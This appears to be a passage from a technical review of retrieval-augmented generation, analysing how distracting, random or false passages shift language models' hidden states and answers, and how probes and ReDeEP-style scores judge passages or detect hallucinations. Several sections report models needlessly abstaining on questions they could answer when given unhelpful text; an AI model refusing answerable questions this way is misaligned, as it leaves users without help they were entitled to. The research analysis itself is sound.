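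A base model and its instruction-tuned version differ in everything the developer did after the initial training, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*. They fine-tuned a model in different ways, which changed how often it refused. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 2.7% of questions without passages and 36.3% with ten passages that resembled the question but lacked the answer.

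Training the model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge raised that second figure to 71.7%. Training it to answer correctly when given a mix of helpful and unhelpful passages lowered the figure to zero. After the mixed training, overall accuracy with ten unhelpful passages, counting both right answers and justified refusals, rose from 29.0% to 43.0%. Zhou and colleagues did not measure hidden-state shifts, but their results show that training can make the refusals that accompany those shifts more common or eliminate them.

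*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a similar drawback in models that developers had trained to abstain whenever the retrieved documents do not state the answer. Answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge, and this training discourages such answers. The prompt template caused part of the change in the smaller model's behaviour, since the original model also abstained more often with it.

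Templates complicate comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) told both kinds of model to extract an answer from the passages or output "NO-RES". With five passages on Natural Questions, the base version of Llama 2 7B answered 30.2% of questions correctly and the chat version 19.2%. Adding the standard chat template reduced the chat version's accuracy to 0.45%. Refusals may not explain the whole drop, because in the study's example the chat model gives the wrong actor's name. Yeh and Li publish their prompts for labelling passages and judging answers, but not the one for answering, so we don't know how its wording affected the refusal rates they report.

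More recent models also abstain more often when given retrieved text. In *MuninAI* (2026), which tested a research assistant, Qwen3.6 abstained on 74.9% of questions with five retrieved abstracts and 22.6% without them. The rates for Qwen3.8 were 49.8% and 4.0%. Both models scored lower with retrieval, and the study attributes the extra abstentions to searches that missed the relevant document.

Retrieval can also reduce refusals. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models abstained less once they had retrieved text, and often gave false answers when that text was insufficient. Differences in models and prompts could explain why these findings conflict. Differences in the passages could too, since Amiraz and colleagues found that models tend to answer when the text resembles the question.

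### Why the size of the shift does not measure harm

In the instruction-tuned Gemma, random passages moved the hidden state furthest but produced the fewest false answers. On easy TriviaQA questions, the model answered wrongly 0.7% of the time with random passages and 29.7% of the time with distracting ones. Removing only the passages that cause the largest shifts would prevent many needless refusals, but it could leave many of the passages that lead to false statements.

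The same large shift can also accompany a good or a bad outcome. With a random passage, Gemma abstained on almost every question, easy or hard. Abstaining hurt on the easy questions, which it would have got right, and helped on the hard ones, which it would probably have got wrong. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the model could answer unaided, as well as the size of the shift.

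False passages are a particular problem for any signal based on refusals. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters with passages edited to support a wrong answer. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing, but when it was misleading they answered 41.6% of questions despite explicit instructions on abstaining. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error.

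Passages can harm a base model's answers without much visible shift in its hidden states. On easy PopQA questions, the base Gemma answered 71.5% correctly with random passages and 46.2% with distracting ones. It rarely abstained in either case, so most of the drop came from wrong answers.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, provide causal evidence from four base models of about 7 billion parameters. They ran each model on a task with and without irrelevant text, on two sets of arithmetic problems and two question-answering sets. At one layer, they replaced the last token's state in the run with irrelevant text with its counterpart from the clean run, and repeated this at each generation step. On average, the replacement restored 97.6% of the accuracy that the irrelevant text had cost, ranging from 85.5% to 108.8% across the four tasks. (A figure above 100% means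 that the model did better than on the clean prompt.)

Almost all of the harm in these tests could therefore be reversed at the last token's state, even though the models had no instruction tuning. The models and tasks differ from those of Yeh and Li, and the layer was not necessarily the final one. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a passage is harmless because a plot shows no drift.

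Kukreja and colleagues also traced part of the damage to a weaker contribution from the question's own words. Placing "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. In the attention heads they identified as carrying the interference, the question contributed less support for the right answer, while the text about computers added little that directly opposed it. This differs from contextual entrainment, in which words from the prompt become more likely, and none of the entrainment heads were among the twenty heads most strongly associated with the interference.

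### Small shifts on hard questions

Yeh and Li interpret the small shift from relevant passages on easy questions as a sign that the passages confirm the model's existing answer. To test this, they took questions that a model answered correctly both with and without a relevant passage, and compared its confidence in the two cases, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens it generated. The passage significantly raised confidence in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set, including all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA but no model on Natural Questions, where Gemma and Llama were slightly less confident with the passage. The support for this interpretation therefore depends on the kind of question.

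The accuracy figures for hard questions cast doubt on their view that the small shift is a sign that relevant passages often fail to influence the model enough. The hard TriviaQA questions are by definition those the instruction-tuned Gemma could not answer without a passage. With a relevant passage, it answered 65.2% of them correctly, so a small change in the hidden state was evidently enough to change the answer. Moving from one place name to another may require much less change than moving from a name to the start of a refusal.

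Yeh and Li also note that instruction-tuned models sometimes make more errors with relevant passages than with distracting ones, and suggest that the cause is unresolved competition between weak memory and the passage. On hard TriviaQA questions, Gemma gave wrong answers to 27.8% with relevant passages and 25.1% with distracting ones. But it abstained on only 7.0% of the questions with relevant passages, compared with 74.2% with distracting ones. Among the questions it tried to answer, it was wrong about 30% of the time with relevant passages and 97% with distracting ones. The difference in abstention rates is enough to explain why the overall error rate was higher with relevant passages.

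### From early layers to late ones

In the plots for Llama 4 on TriviaQA, prompts with relevant, distracting and random passages largely overlap at layer 12. By layer 23, prompts with random passages form a separate cluster. Prompts with relevant and distracting passages stay mixed until around layer 35 and still partly overlap at the final layer. Yeh and Li conclude that models detect an obvious change of subject early but need much more processing to distinguish a useful passage from one that merely resembles the question.

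The probes partly support the early overlap. They separated relevant from random passages with an accuracy of 0.49 to 0.77 across the four question sets. The higher values, all for Qwen, suggest that its early layers already contain some information about relevance. No probe tested the late overlap between relevant and distracting passages. These passages may still differ in directions that the two-dimensional plot doesn't show, and a trained classifier could find that difference.

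The plots also show that prompts with relevant passages start far from those without passages and move towards them in the later layers. The probe distances on TriviaQA likewise shrink between the middle and final layers for all three models, for example from 0.54 to 0.31 for Gemma. On StrategyQA, however, Llama's distance falls only from 0.46 to 0.44. The plots for base models show a similar convergence, so instruction tuning is unlikely to be the main cause.

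Yeh and Li attribute the convergence to later layers giving more weight to parametric knowledge, but the evidence doesn't establish this. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that training directly optimises the last position's final state for predicting the next token. If memory and a passage both lead to "Sheppey", the final states should become similar whichever source the model used. On hard questions, a relevant passage also often corrects the model's wrong answer, which would be difficult if memory dominated the final layers.

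### One relevant passage among several

To test mixed search results, Yeh and Li combined one relevant passage with three distracting or three random ones, in shuffled order. In the plots, the final states stayed close to those for the relevant passage alone, and the refusals largely disappeared. Given one relevant and three random passages, the instruction-tuned Gemma answered 87.7% of easy TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 1.7% when given only a random passage.

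Zhou and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 7B. Replacing one of ten unhelpful passages with a supporting one reduced refusals from 36.3% to zero, and the model answered 86.3% of the questions correctly.

The extra passages still caused harm, especially distracting ones. Adding three distracting passages to a relevant one lowered accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by 1 to 9 percentage points on easy questions and 8 to 24 on hard ones. Random passages had less consistent effects. On hard PopQA questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 57.1% with distracting passages but rose to 93.8% with random ones, although that group had only 48 questions.

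The probes mostly confirm that adding distracting passages to a relevant one changed the final states little. On three of the four question sets, they separated prompts with the added passages from prompts without them at an accuracy of 0.46 to 0.74. The states were clearly distinguishable on StrategyQA, where accuracy reached 0.98 for Gemma and 0.93 for Llama. Similar states did not guarantee similar answers, however. On PopQA, Qwen lost 24 points even though probe accuracy was only 0.67.

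Yeh and Li suggest that operators can retrieve more passages and filter them less strictly if at least one is likely to be relevant. When they gave the models all 20 retrieved passages, all three did better on easy Natural Questions items than with a single relevant passage, perhaps because several of the 20 contained useful evidence. Results were often worse on hard questions, where a model depends on retrieval, so filtering still matters most there. Qwen fell from 81.0% to 58.5% on PopQA, and Gemma from 44.3% to 24.2% on StrategyQA.

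## Classifiers that judge passages from hidden states

Yeh and Li's plots don't show whether a trained classifier could tell a relevant passage from a distracting one by the hidden states they produce. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues had already tested nearly the same comparison in *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation* (November 2024). Their best classifier was right about 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mainly used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model released in 2023, so current models may give different figures.

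### Building a probe

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for truth, trained on a model's activations for true and false statements. A probe that judges passages works the same way, but is trained on activations for questions paired with passages.

Zeng and colleagues tested helpfulness with questions from Natural Questions. For each question, the positive example was a passage that answers it, and the negative example was a distracting passage, the highest-ranked search result that did not contain the answer. They illustrate the problem of distracting passages with a question about the year Einstein won the Nobel Prize and a passage that says only that he was born in Ulm in 1879 and later emigrated.

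They then ran the model on each prompt and recorded the last prompt token's hidden state at the final layer, which gave one labeled vector per question-passage pair. They trained the classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative vectors and tested it on the rest.

Their simpler classifier is based on PCA. It begins by subtracting negative states from positive ones:

Dₙ = (−1)ⁿ (vₙ⁺ − vₙ⁻)

Here vₙ⁺ and vₙ⁻ are the nth positive and negative hidden states. The factor (−1)ⁿ flips the sign of every other difference. PCA normally subtracts the average before it looks for directions of large variation, so if all the differences pointed the same way, this step would remove the direction that separates the two classes. Alternating the signs keeps the average close to zero, so subtracting it leaves that direction in place.

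Zeng and colleagues projected each hidden state onto the top two directions and fitted a logistic regression, which needs only two weights and an offset. Directions found from the differences between two classes are more likely to separate them than the directions of greatest overall variation in Yeh and Li's plots.

The other classifier uses contrastive learning. A small neural network f converts each hidden state into a new vector, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

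L = ½ ‖f(vᵢ⁺) − f(vₖ⁺)‖² + max(0, m − ‖f(vᵢ⁺) − f(vⱼ⁻)‖²)

The loss falls when two positive examples move closer together. It also falls when a positive and a negative example move apart, until the squared distance between them reaches the margin m. To judge a new passage, the classifier computes the average cosine similarity between the passage's converted state and those of the positive training examples, and accepts the passage if this average exceeds a threshold t. Raising t rejects more bad passages, but also more good ones.

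The choice of layer matters too. The first few layers gave poor results on every task Zeng and colleagues tried. The last few were best for predicting whether the model knew an answer, but some middle layers did better than the last one at judging passages. The researchers recommend choosing the layer on a separate validation set. Choosing it by its test score would make the reported accuracy slightly too high, because the top layer's lead is probably partly due to chance.

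### Knowledge, helpfulness and contradiction

Zeng and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of four tasks. These are the accuracies for Mistral:

| Task | Positive examples | Negative examples | Training data | PCA | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know the answer? | Questions most models can answer | Questions on new or obscure facts | 100 + 100 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
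| Is the passage helpful, if the model can't answer unaided? | Passage with the answer | Top search result without it | 100 + 100 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Is the passage helpful, if the model can answer unaided? | Passage with the answer | Top search result without it | 100 + 100 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Does the passage agree with the model's memory? | Evidence for the right answer | Evidence for a wrong answer | 114 pairs | 0.91 | 0.95 |

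Asking the model directly and using its output probabilities both gave lower accuracy on all four tasks. Llama 2 7B gave similar results to Mistral, with contrastive accuracies of 0.76, 0.81, 0.89 and 0.97.

The labels for the knowledge task came from a dataset that sorts questions by whether most language models can answer them, not from Mistral's own answers. So the classifier may have learned to recognise recent or obscure subjects, which isn't quite the same as detecting what Mistral knows. Of the questions the contrastive version classed as known, 28% came from the unanswerable group.

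In the two helpfulness tasks, "helpful" means that the passage directly addresses the question. None of the negative examples was written to support a wrong answer, so these tests don't show how the classifier would judge a passage that was. It might well label the false sentence about Thanet as helpful, because that sentence directly addresses the Kent question.

The contradiction task did include false passages, and its 95% accuracy is the most impressive result. According to the study's appendix, the dataset's creators generated supporting text for both right and wrong answers, so the classifier is unlikely to have relied only on signs of machine writing. But Zeng and colleagues used only questions that Mistral answered correctly. Every passage that contradicted its memory was therefore also false, so the test can't show whether the classifier detected contradiction or falsehood. They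 acknowledge that judging a passage is harder when the model doesn't know the answer, and may require outside sources.

The accuracies also depend on the mix of passages. The published precision and recall imply that when the model could not answer unaided, the contrastive classifier accepted 82% of helpful passages and about 20% of unhelpful ones. Half the test passages were helpful, so 80% of those it accepted were helpful. Real search results usually contain a smaller share of helpful passages. If only 2 of 20 were helpful, the classifier would accept on average 1.6 helpful passages and 3.7 unhelpful ones. About 30% of the accepted passages would then be helpful, which is still three times the share in the search results. For contradictions, the same calculation suggests that about one false passage in ten would get through.

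### Discarding passages partway through the model

Zeng and colleagues read the hidden state after the model had processed the whole prompt through every layer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *END* (short for "early noise dropping"), tried to reject unhelpful text sooner. Their system splits a long context into chunks, attaches the question to each and runs them in parallel through the model's first 13 layers. A logistic regression then scores each chunk from its last token's hidden state. The system keeps the top 30%, joins them and runs the model again from the start to produce an answer. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Jin and colleagues estimate that this requires about half the computation of processing all the chunks in full.

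The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and an artificial task. In the artificial task, the model must find an object described by its name, material, colour, brand and type among 12 similar descriptions. Llama's accuracy was 100% when the false descriptions shared no attributes with the target and 8% when they shared four.

The probe nearly always kept the useful chunk. Its recall, the share of useful chunks it kept, was 0.99 on the hardest version of the artificial task and between 0.92 and 1.0 on the two question sets. Keeping 30% of the chunks at random would give a recall of about 0.30. But high recall is easier to reach when the system can keep several chunks, and these figures don't show how many useless chunks it kept.

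To check what the probe was using, Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on models whose weights were random except for the original token embeddings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for the trained models. If half the chunks were useful, marking every chunk as useful would give an F1 of 0.67, so the random models may have provided almost no information. Most of the signal therefore comes from the trained model's processing.

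They also changed the prompt without retraining the probe. Moving the question before the context reduced recall to between 0.68 and 0.84 on the two real question sets. Removing the question reduced it to 0.36, close to the level of random selection. The probe evidently depends on how the passage relates to the question, not just on some general quality of the text.

Selecting better chunks did not always improve the answers. The largest gains came on the hardest artificial task, in which the distractors were almost identical to the target. Llama's accuracy there rose from 7% with all the chunks to 68% with the selected ones. On the harder version of Natural Questions, its answer F1, a measure of word overlap with the accepted answer, rose from 58.2 to 61.5, but on TriviaQA it fell from 37.8 to 37.3. Mistral's score on the easier Natural Questions set fell from 61.8 to 57.5, even though the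 probe kept nearly every useful chunk.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yeh and Li, whose early-layer probes could barely separate relevant passages from random ones on TriviaQA. The difference may be partly one of terminology, since the layer they call early, layer 13, is about two-fifths of the way through a 32-layer model and close to the middle layers that worked well for Zeng and colleagues. Yeh and Li also applied PCA before training, which could have discarded a direction that varies little but indicates relevance. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama with 80 layers reached its best probe performance at around the same layer number as the 8-billion-parameter version, so the useful depth may not scale with model size.

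### Detecting conflicts one statement at a time

A passage can contain several claims, only one of which is false. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents ProbeRAG, a system that checks claims separately. GPT-4o first breaks the retrieved text into single-fact sentences, and the system keeps the ten whose vectors are most similar to the question's. It then feeds each one to the model and uses a small neural network to classify the resulting hidden state as agreeing or conflicting with the model's memory.

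The training data came from MQuAKE, a dataset made to test methods of changing facts stored in a model. It pairs original facts with altered versions, which makes it easy to label the original as aligned and the altered version as conflicting. These labels are reliable only if the model knows the original fact. Probes for Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral were 96.5% to 98.4% accurate on new MQuAKE examples and 80% to 89% accurate on three other datasets.

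Like the contradiction classifier of Zeng and colleagues, ProbeRAG's probe measures agreement with the model's memory. But while Zeng and colleagues discard a passage that contradicts what the model knows, ProbeRAG marks the conflicting sentence and trains the model to attend more to it. Because ProbeRAG aims for faithfulness to the retrieved text, correctly detecting a conflict could make the model repeat a false claim more reliably.

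The probe needed more training data than the classifiers from Zeng and colleagues, which worked with 114 pairs. A two-layer network trained on 200 examples was 56.4% accurate, compared with 49.6% for a random probe. A three-layer network trained on 1,000 examples reached 86.7%, and a five-layer one trained on 5,000 reached 87.4%. The network and the training set grew together, so these results can't separate their effects. Zeng and colleagues may have needed fewer examples because their test examples came from the same dataset as their training examples, and because their PCA version had few parameters to fit.

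ProbeRAG separates facts in this way because its developers found that irrelevant text obscures the difference between aligned and conflicting hidden states. They say this noise systematically increases the entropy, or disorder, of the states. Their evidence is mainly a t-SNE plot, which arranges vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Aligned and conflicting statements form separate clusters, and the boundary between them becomes less clear when noise is present. But t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters, and a linear probe might still find a boundary that the plot doesn't show.

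The developers found some indirect support for this when they skipped the preparation and only split the text into sentences. With Llama 3.1, answer F1 on one dataset fell from 74.4 to 62.1. A less accurate probe may not be the cause, because removing irrelevant sentences also gives the model a cleaner prompt to answer from. Testing the same probe on the same facts with increasing amounts of irrelevant text would show whether that text makes the probe less accurate.

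The difference between aligned and conflicting states also tended to grow with depth, though unevenly. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measured divergence between the two groups was 0.32 at layer 2, 0.23 at layer 8 and 0.66 at layer 32. This is consistent with the poor results Zeng and colleagues got from the first few layers, but it doesn't show that one layer is best for every model.

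### Predicting whether the answer is right

Judging a passage is different from predicting whether the model's answer will be right, because a model can answer correctly from memory after reading a useless passage, or misread a good one. A probe's labels determine which of the two it learns to do, even if the hidden states are the same.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two linear probes trained on the same model's hidden states. One predicted the right option and the other predicted the option the model would choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. The probe for the right option was less accurate, but it still picked the right option more often than the model did. A hidden state can therefore contain information pointing to the right option even when the model chooses another.

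Liu and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether a model's answer was right when it received no passage. Unlike the knowledge labels used by Zeng and colleagues, theirs came from each model's own answers. One version used the hidden state from the step that generates the first answer token. Another used the logit lens to compute several features at each layer, including

- the entropy of the word distribution, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many words;
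- the rank of the word the model went on to produce;
- the cross-entropy, or negative log-probability, of that word.

The table compares the results on TriviaQA with the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. The hidden-state figures are for the best layer, so they may be slightly too high.

| Model | Majority accuracy | Hidden-state accuracy | Logit-lens accuracy | Hidden-state AUC | Logit-lens AUC |
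|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.699 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.647 | 0.790 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.591 | 0.679 | 0.779 | 0.631 | 0.847 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.621 | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.647 | 0.835 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.616 | 0.747 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.567 | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.774 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.565 | 0.749 | 0.729 | 0.735 | 0.812 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the result as about 75% accuracy. This is well above the majority baseline of about 57% for the Qwen models, but only slightly above Gemma's much higher baseline. They also describe hidden states as nearly as good as logit-lens features. This is fair for accuracy, but on TriviaQA hidden states had an average AUC of only 0.68, compared with 0.81 for the logit lens.

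The most important logit-lens features were the entropy and cross-entropy at the final layer, which describe the model's ordinary output probabilities. But for all six models, a classifier that used only the earlier layers did better than one that used only the final layer. The earlier layers thus seem to add information beyond the output, although they also give the classifier many more features.

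Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, obtained stronger results from hidden states with a simpler method. They recorded the state at the last token of the question, before the model generated anything. They then averaged the states for questions the model answered correctly (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀), and drew a direction from one average to the other:

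w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here h is the state for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means the state lies towards the correctly answered questions. On TriviaQA, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 across six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A random forest splits on one coordinate at a time, so it may miss a signal spread thinly over thousands of coordinates. That could explain some of the gap between these results and Liu and colleagues' hidden-state results, though the models and prompts also differed. Training the direction on about 160 questions gave good results, and training it on 2,560 did as well as using the full set of 48,540.

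For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the same labels to train a classifier that had no access to the model's internals, only to vectors that OpenAI's embedding model computed from the question text. On TriviaQA its AUC was 0.76 to 0.85, higher than the probe's for five of the six models. Much of what a correctness probe detects on familiar kinds of questions may therefore be question difficulty, which a classifier can infer from the wording alone. The probe usually did better than the text-based classifier on other sets of factual questions, so the hidden states do seem to contain information more specific to the model.

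That extra information seems to reflect a model's confidence more than its correctness. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores, below those it answered incorrectly. Some confident errors had high scores, such as Mistral's answer that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882.

The probe failed on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.60. One likely reason is that a correct answer depends on calculations the model hasn't begun when the probe reads its state. One of the models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, was trained to reason at length, but the experimenters gave it the same prompts as the others and did not ask it to reason. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest predicting success on such problems by reading the hidden states at successive points while the model works.

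## Scores for how much an answer draws on the passage and on memory

A probe may predict that an answer is wrong without showing whether the model took it from the passage or from memory. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these sources with two scores. One is based on attention, which carries text from the passage, and the other on the feed-forward layers, which they assumed add recalled knowledge. Together the scores flag answers that stray from the retrieved text. Liu and colleagues later used the same scores to judge the passage rather than the answer.

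### The external context score

The external context score (ECS) measures how closely an answer token resembles the parts of the passage that an attention head focused on. For one head and one answer token, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the head's attention weights from the answer token to every token of the retrieved text.
2. Keep the 10% of context tokens with the highest weights.
3. Average the final-layer hidden states of those tokens.
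4. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's own final-layer state.

If I is the set of tokens kept and xⱼ is the final-layer state of token j, then for answer token n

e = (1/|I|) Σ xⱼ, summed over j in I

ECS(n) = e·xₙ / (‖e‖ ‖xₙ‖)

Each head would keep 20 tokens from a 200-token passage. For a smaller example, suppose a head kept only two, with states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3). If the answer token's state is (0.6, 0.8), its cosine similarity to that average is 0.82. The score for a whole answer is the average of its tokens' scores.

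Each head gets its own ECS, but the scores differ only because the heads select different context tokens. The formula always compares hidden states from the final layer, even for a head in layer 2. Those states are used to predict the next word, so a high ECS may partly mean that similar words tend to follow the tokens being compared. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden states represented meaning well, and they describe both of their scores as intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

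### The parametric knowledge score

The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before the layer and again just after it. This gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, p and q, and the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

PKS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

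KL(p ‖ m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) weighted by p. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and stays the same if p and q are swapped. As with ECS, the score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

Suppose only two words are possible, and a layer changes the probabilities of "Sheppey" and "Thanet" from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. Then m is (0.7, 0.3) and the PKS is about 0.10. The PKS would be the same if the layer had pushed the prediction just as far towards "Thanet", because the score measures the size of a change but not its direction.

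PKS doesn't record the source of the change either, so a layer that made a name copied from the passage more likely would also raise the "memory" score.

The two studies leave it unclear what a high PKS means. Sun and colleagues compared hallucinated answers with correct ones that the model could also produce without any passage, and PKS was lower for the answers the model knew. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, expected models to be more confident when they used more parametric knowledge. When their random forests predicted correctness from the PKS of every layer instead of from hidden states, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set. PKS clearly contains some information about correctness on open questions, but a random forest can link either high or low values to correctness, so this doesn't show that high PKS means knowledge.

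### Choosing heads and layers

Sun and colleagues developed the scores on Llama 2 7B and RAGTruth, a dataset of news summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data, in which people marked the unsupported or contradictory parts. They assumed that the retrieved text was accurate and relevant, and they use "hallucination" to mean a departure from that text.

The average ECS was higher for faithful answers than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. PKS was higher for hallucinated answers, mainly in the later layers. ReDeEP, a detector based on these findings, uses only some of the heads and layers.

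For attention, it uses "copying heads", which raise the score of a word when they attend to it, so attending to "Sheppey" makes "Sheppey" a more likely output. Multiplying a head's weights by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of how attending to each vocabulary item affects the score of every item. A large share of positive eigenvalues in this table indicates copying. Computing the eigenvalues takes a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues estimate the balance of positive and negative ones from the trace, which is the sum of the table's diagonal, and from bounds on where the eigenvalues can lie. They describe ranking heads by the absolute value of the trace, so a head that strongly suppresses the words it attends to could rank as high as one that copies them.

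The copying rank correlated moderately (0.41) with the gap in ECS between faithful and hallucinated answers. But nearly every head showed such a gap, so it isn't specific to copying heads. For the feed-forward part, ReDeEP uses what Sun and colleagues call "knowledge FFNs", the layers whose PKS correlates most strongly with hallucination.

To test whether the copying heads and knowledge FFNs affect the model's output, they replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random numbers, and separately multiplied the output of five knowledge FFNs by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of the faithful answers much more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers did. These parts of the model evidently matter for producing faithful text, but the experiment doesn't show that ECS measures use of the passage or that PKS measures use of memory.

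A low ECS could mean that the heads attended to the wrong part of the passage or that the model lost the information they retrieved. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o check, for hallucinated answers, whether the most attended span contained the information that the answer contradicted. It did in 77.5% of cases, so the heads had usually attended to the right part. This is a reason not to treat attention weights alone as a measure of how much an answer draws on the passage.

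### ReDeEP's detector and its results

ReDeEP combines the scores in a linear formula. For a token t, with F the chosen layers and A the chosen heads,

H(t) = α Σ PKS(t, l) − β Σ ECS(t, l, h), summed over l in F and over (l, h) in A

A high H means the token probably departs from the passage. The weights α and β are both positive, and the score for an answer is again the average over its tokens. H includes both scores because an answer with a middling ECS is more suspicious if the feed-forward layers also changed the prediction a lot.

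A second version uses the answering model's attention to match each chunk of the answer with a chunk of the passage, then measures how similar the two are with a separate embedding model. Only the matching step uses the answering model's internals.

The table gives AUCs for detecting hallucinations on RAGTruth. The columns for single scores refer to the token version.

| Model | PKS alone | ECS alone | Both, by token | Both, by chunk | Best other method |
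|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |

Adding PKS to ECS raises the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The lead over the best other method is also small, about 0.02 for the Llama 2 models and 0.04 for Llama 3. For Llama 2 13B, that method was a linear probe on hidden states. On Dolly (AC), a dataset of summarisation, question-answering and extraction tasks with accurate context, the chunk version outperformed the alternatives, with AUCs of 0.735 to 0.842 against at most 0.721.

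Some of the comparisons may be unreliable. The published figures for four of the other methods are identical to four decimal places for Llama 2 7B and 13B, which looks like a copying error. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) reran one of the four, a measure of entropy, and reported an AUC of 0.768 on the 13B model rather than the published 0.591, which is still below ReDeEP's.

The detector also needs tuning for each model and dataset. The best settings used between 1 and 11 attention heads and between 1 and 30 feed-forward layers. For Llama 3 8B, the token version used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth but only one on Dolly. This much variation within one model makes it doubtful that there is a fixed set of "knowledge" layers.

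### Turning the scores on the passage

To approximate the contextual log-likelihood gain without the right answer, Liu and colleagues reversed the signs in ReDeEP's formula and defined

Ψ(Q, C) = ECS(Q, C) − λ · PKS(Q, C)

where Q is the question and C the passage. A high Ψ is supposed to mean that the answer relied on the passage, and a low one that memory dominated or that the passage confused the model. To compare two passages, they subtract:

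ΔΨ(Q, C₁, C₂) = Ψ(Q, C₁) − Ψ(Q, C₂)

They average ECS over all attention heads and both scores over all layers, which removes most of the tuning needed to choose heads and layers. But this also mixes the heads that copy from the passage with hundreds that do other things, which probably makes ECS closer to a general measure of how much the answer resembles the passage.

PKS values are usually much smaller than ECS values, and Sun and colleagues had to multiply theirs by 100,000 to plot them. The factor λ puts the two on the same scale. Liu and colleagues set it for each model so that the average PKS, after scaling, equals the average ECS across all training questions and all types of passage:

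λ = mean ECS / mean PKS

In an invented example, the mean ECS is 0.40 and the mean PKS is 0.05, so λ is 8. One passage for the Kent question gives an ECS of 0.45 and a PKS of 0.04, and another gives an ECS of 0.42 and a PKS of 0.06.

Ψ₁ = 0.45 − 8 × 0.04 = 0.13

Ψ₂ = 0.42 − 8 × 0.06 = −0.06

The difference is 0.19, so the method ranks the first passage higher. Only 0.03 of that difference comes from ECS, and the other 0.16 comes from PKS. Two scores with matched averages can still vary by different amounts, and the one that varies more relative to its average will tend to determine which passage ranks higher.

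The choice of λ makes Ψ average zero over the training data, so the negative Ψ₂ only means that the second passage scored below average for this collection, not that it did harm. Liu and colleagues therefore use Ψ to compare passages for the same question. To accept or reject a single passage, an operator would have to find a cut-off separately.

The choice of λ can also change which passage scores higher. Suppose one passage has an ECS of 0.50 and a PKS of 0.06, and another has an ECS of 0.44 and a PKS of 0.05. The second scores higher when λ is 8 (0.04 against 0.02), but the first scores higher when λ is 5 (0.20 against 0.19). Since λ depends on the mix of passages used to compute it, using a collection with more irrelevant text could change how the same two passages rank.

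### What happens when the passage is false

ReDeEP assumes the passage is correct and checks whether the answer follows it. Ψ has to infer the passage's quality from how the model answered. The table shows the result each method would give in four cases if ECS and PKS worked exactly as intended.

| Passage | Answer | ReDeEP's verdict | Verdict from Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Sheppey", from the passage | Faithful | Good passage |
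| Correct | "Thanet", from memory | Hallucination | Bad passage (mistaken) |
| Incorrect | "Thanet", from the passage | Faithful | Good passage (mistaken) |
| Incorrect | "Sheppey", from memory | Hallucination, though the answer is right | Bad passage |

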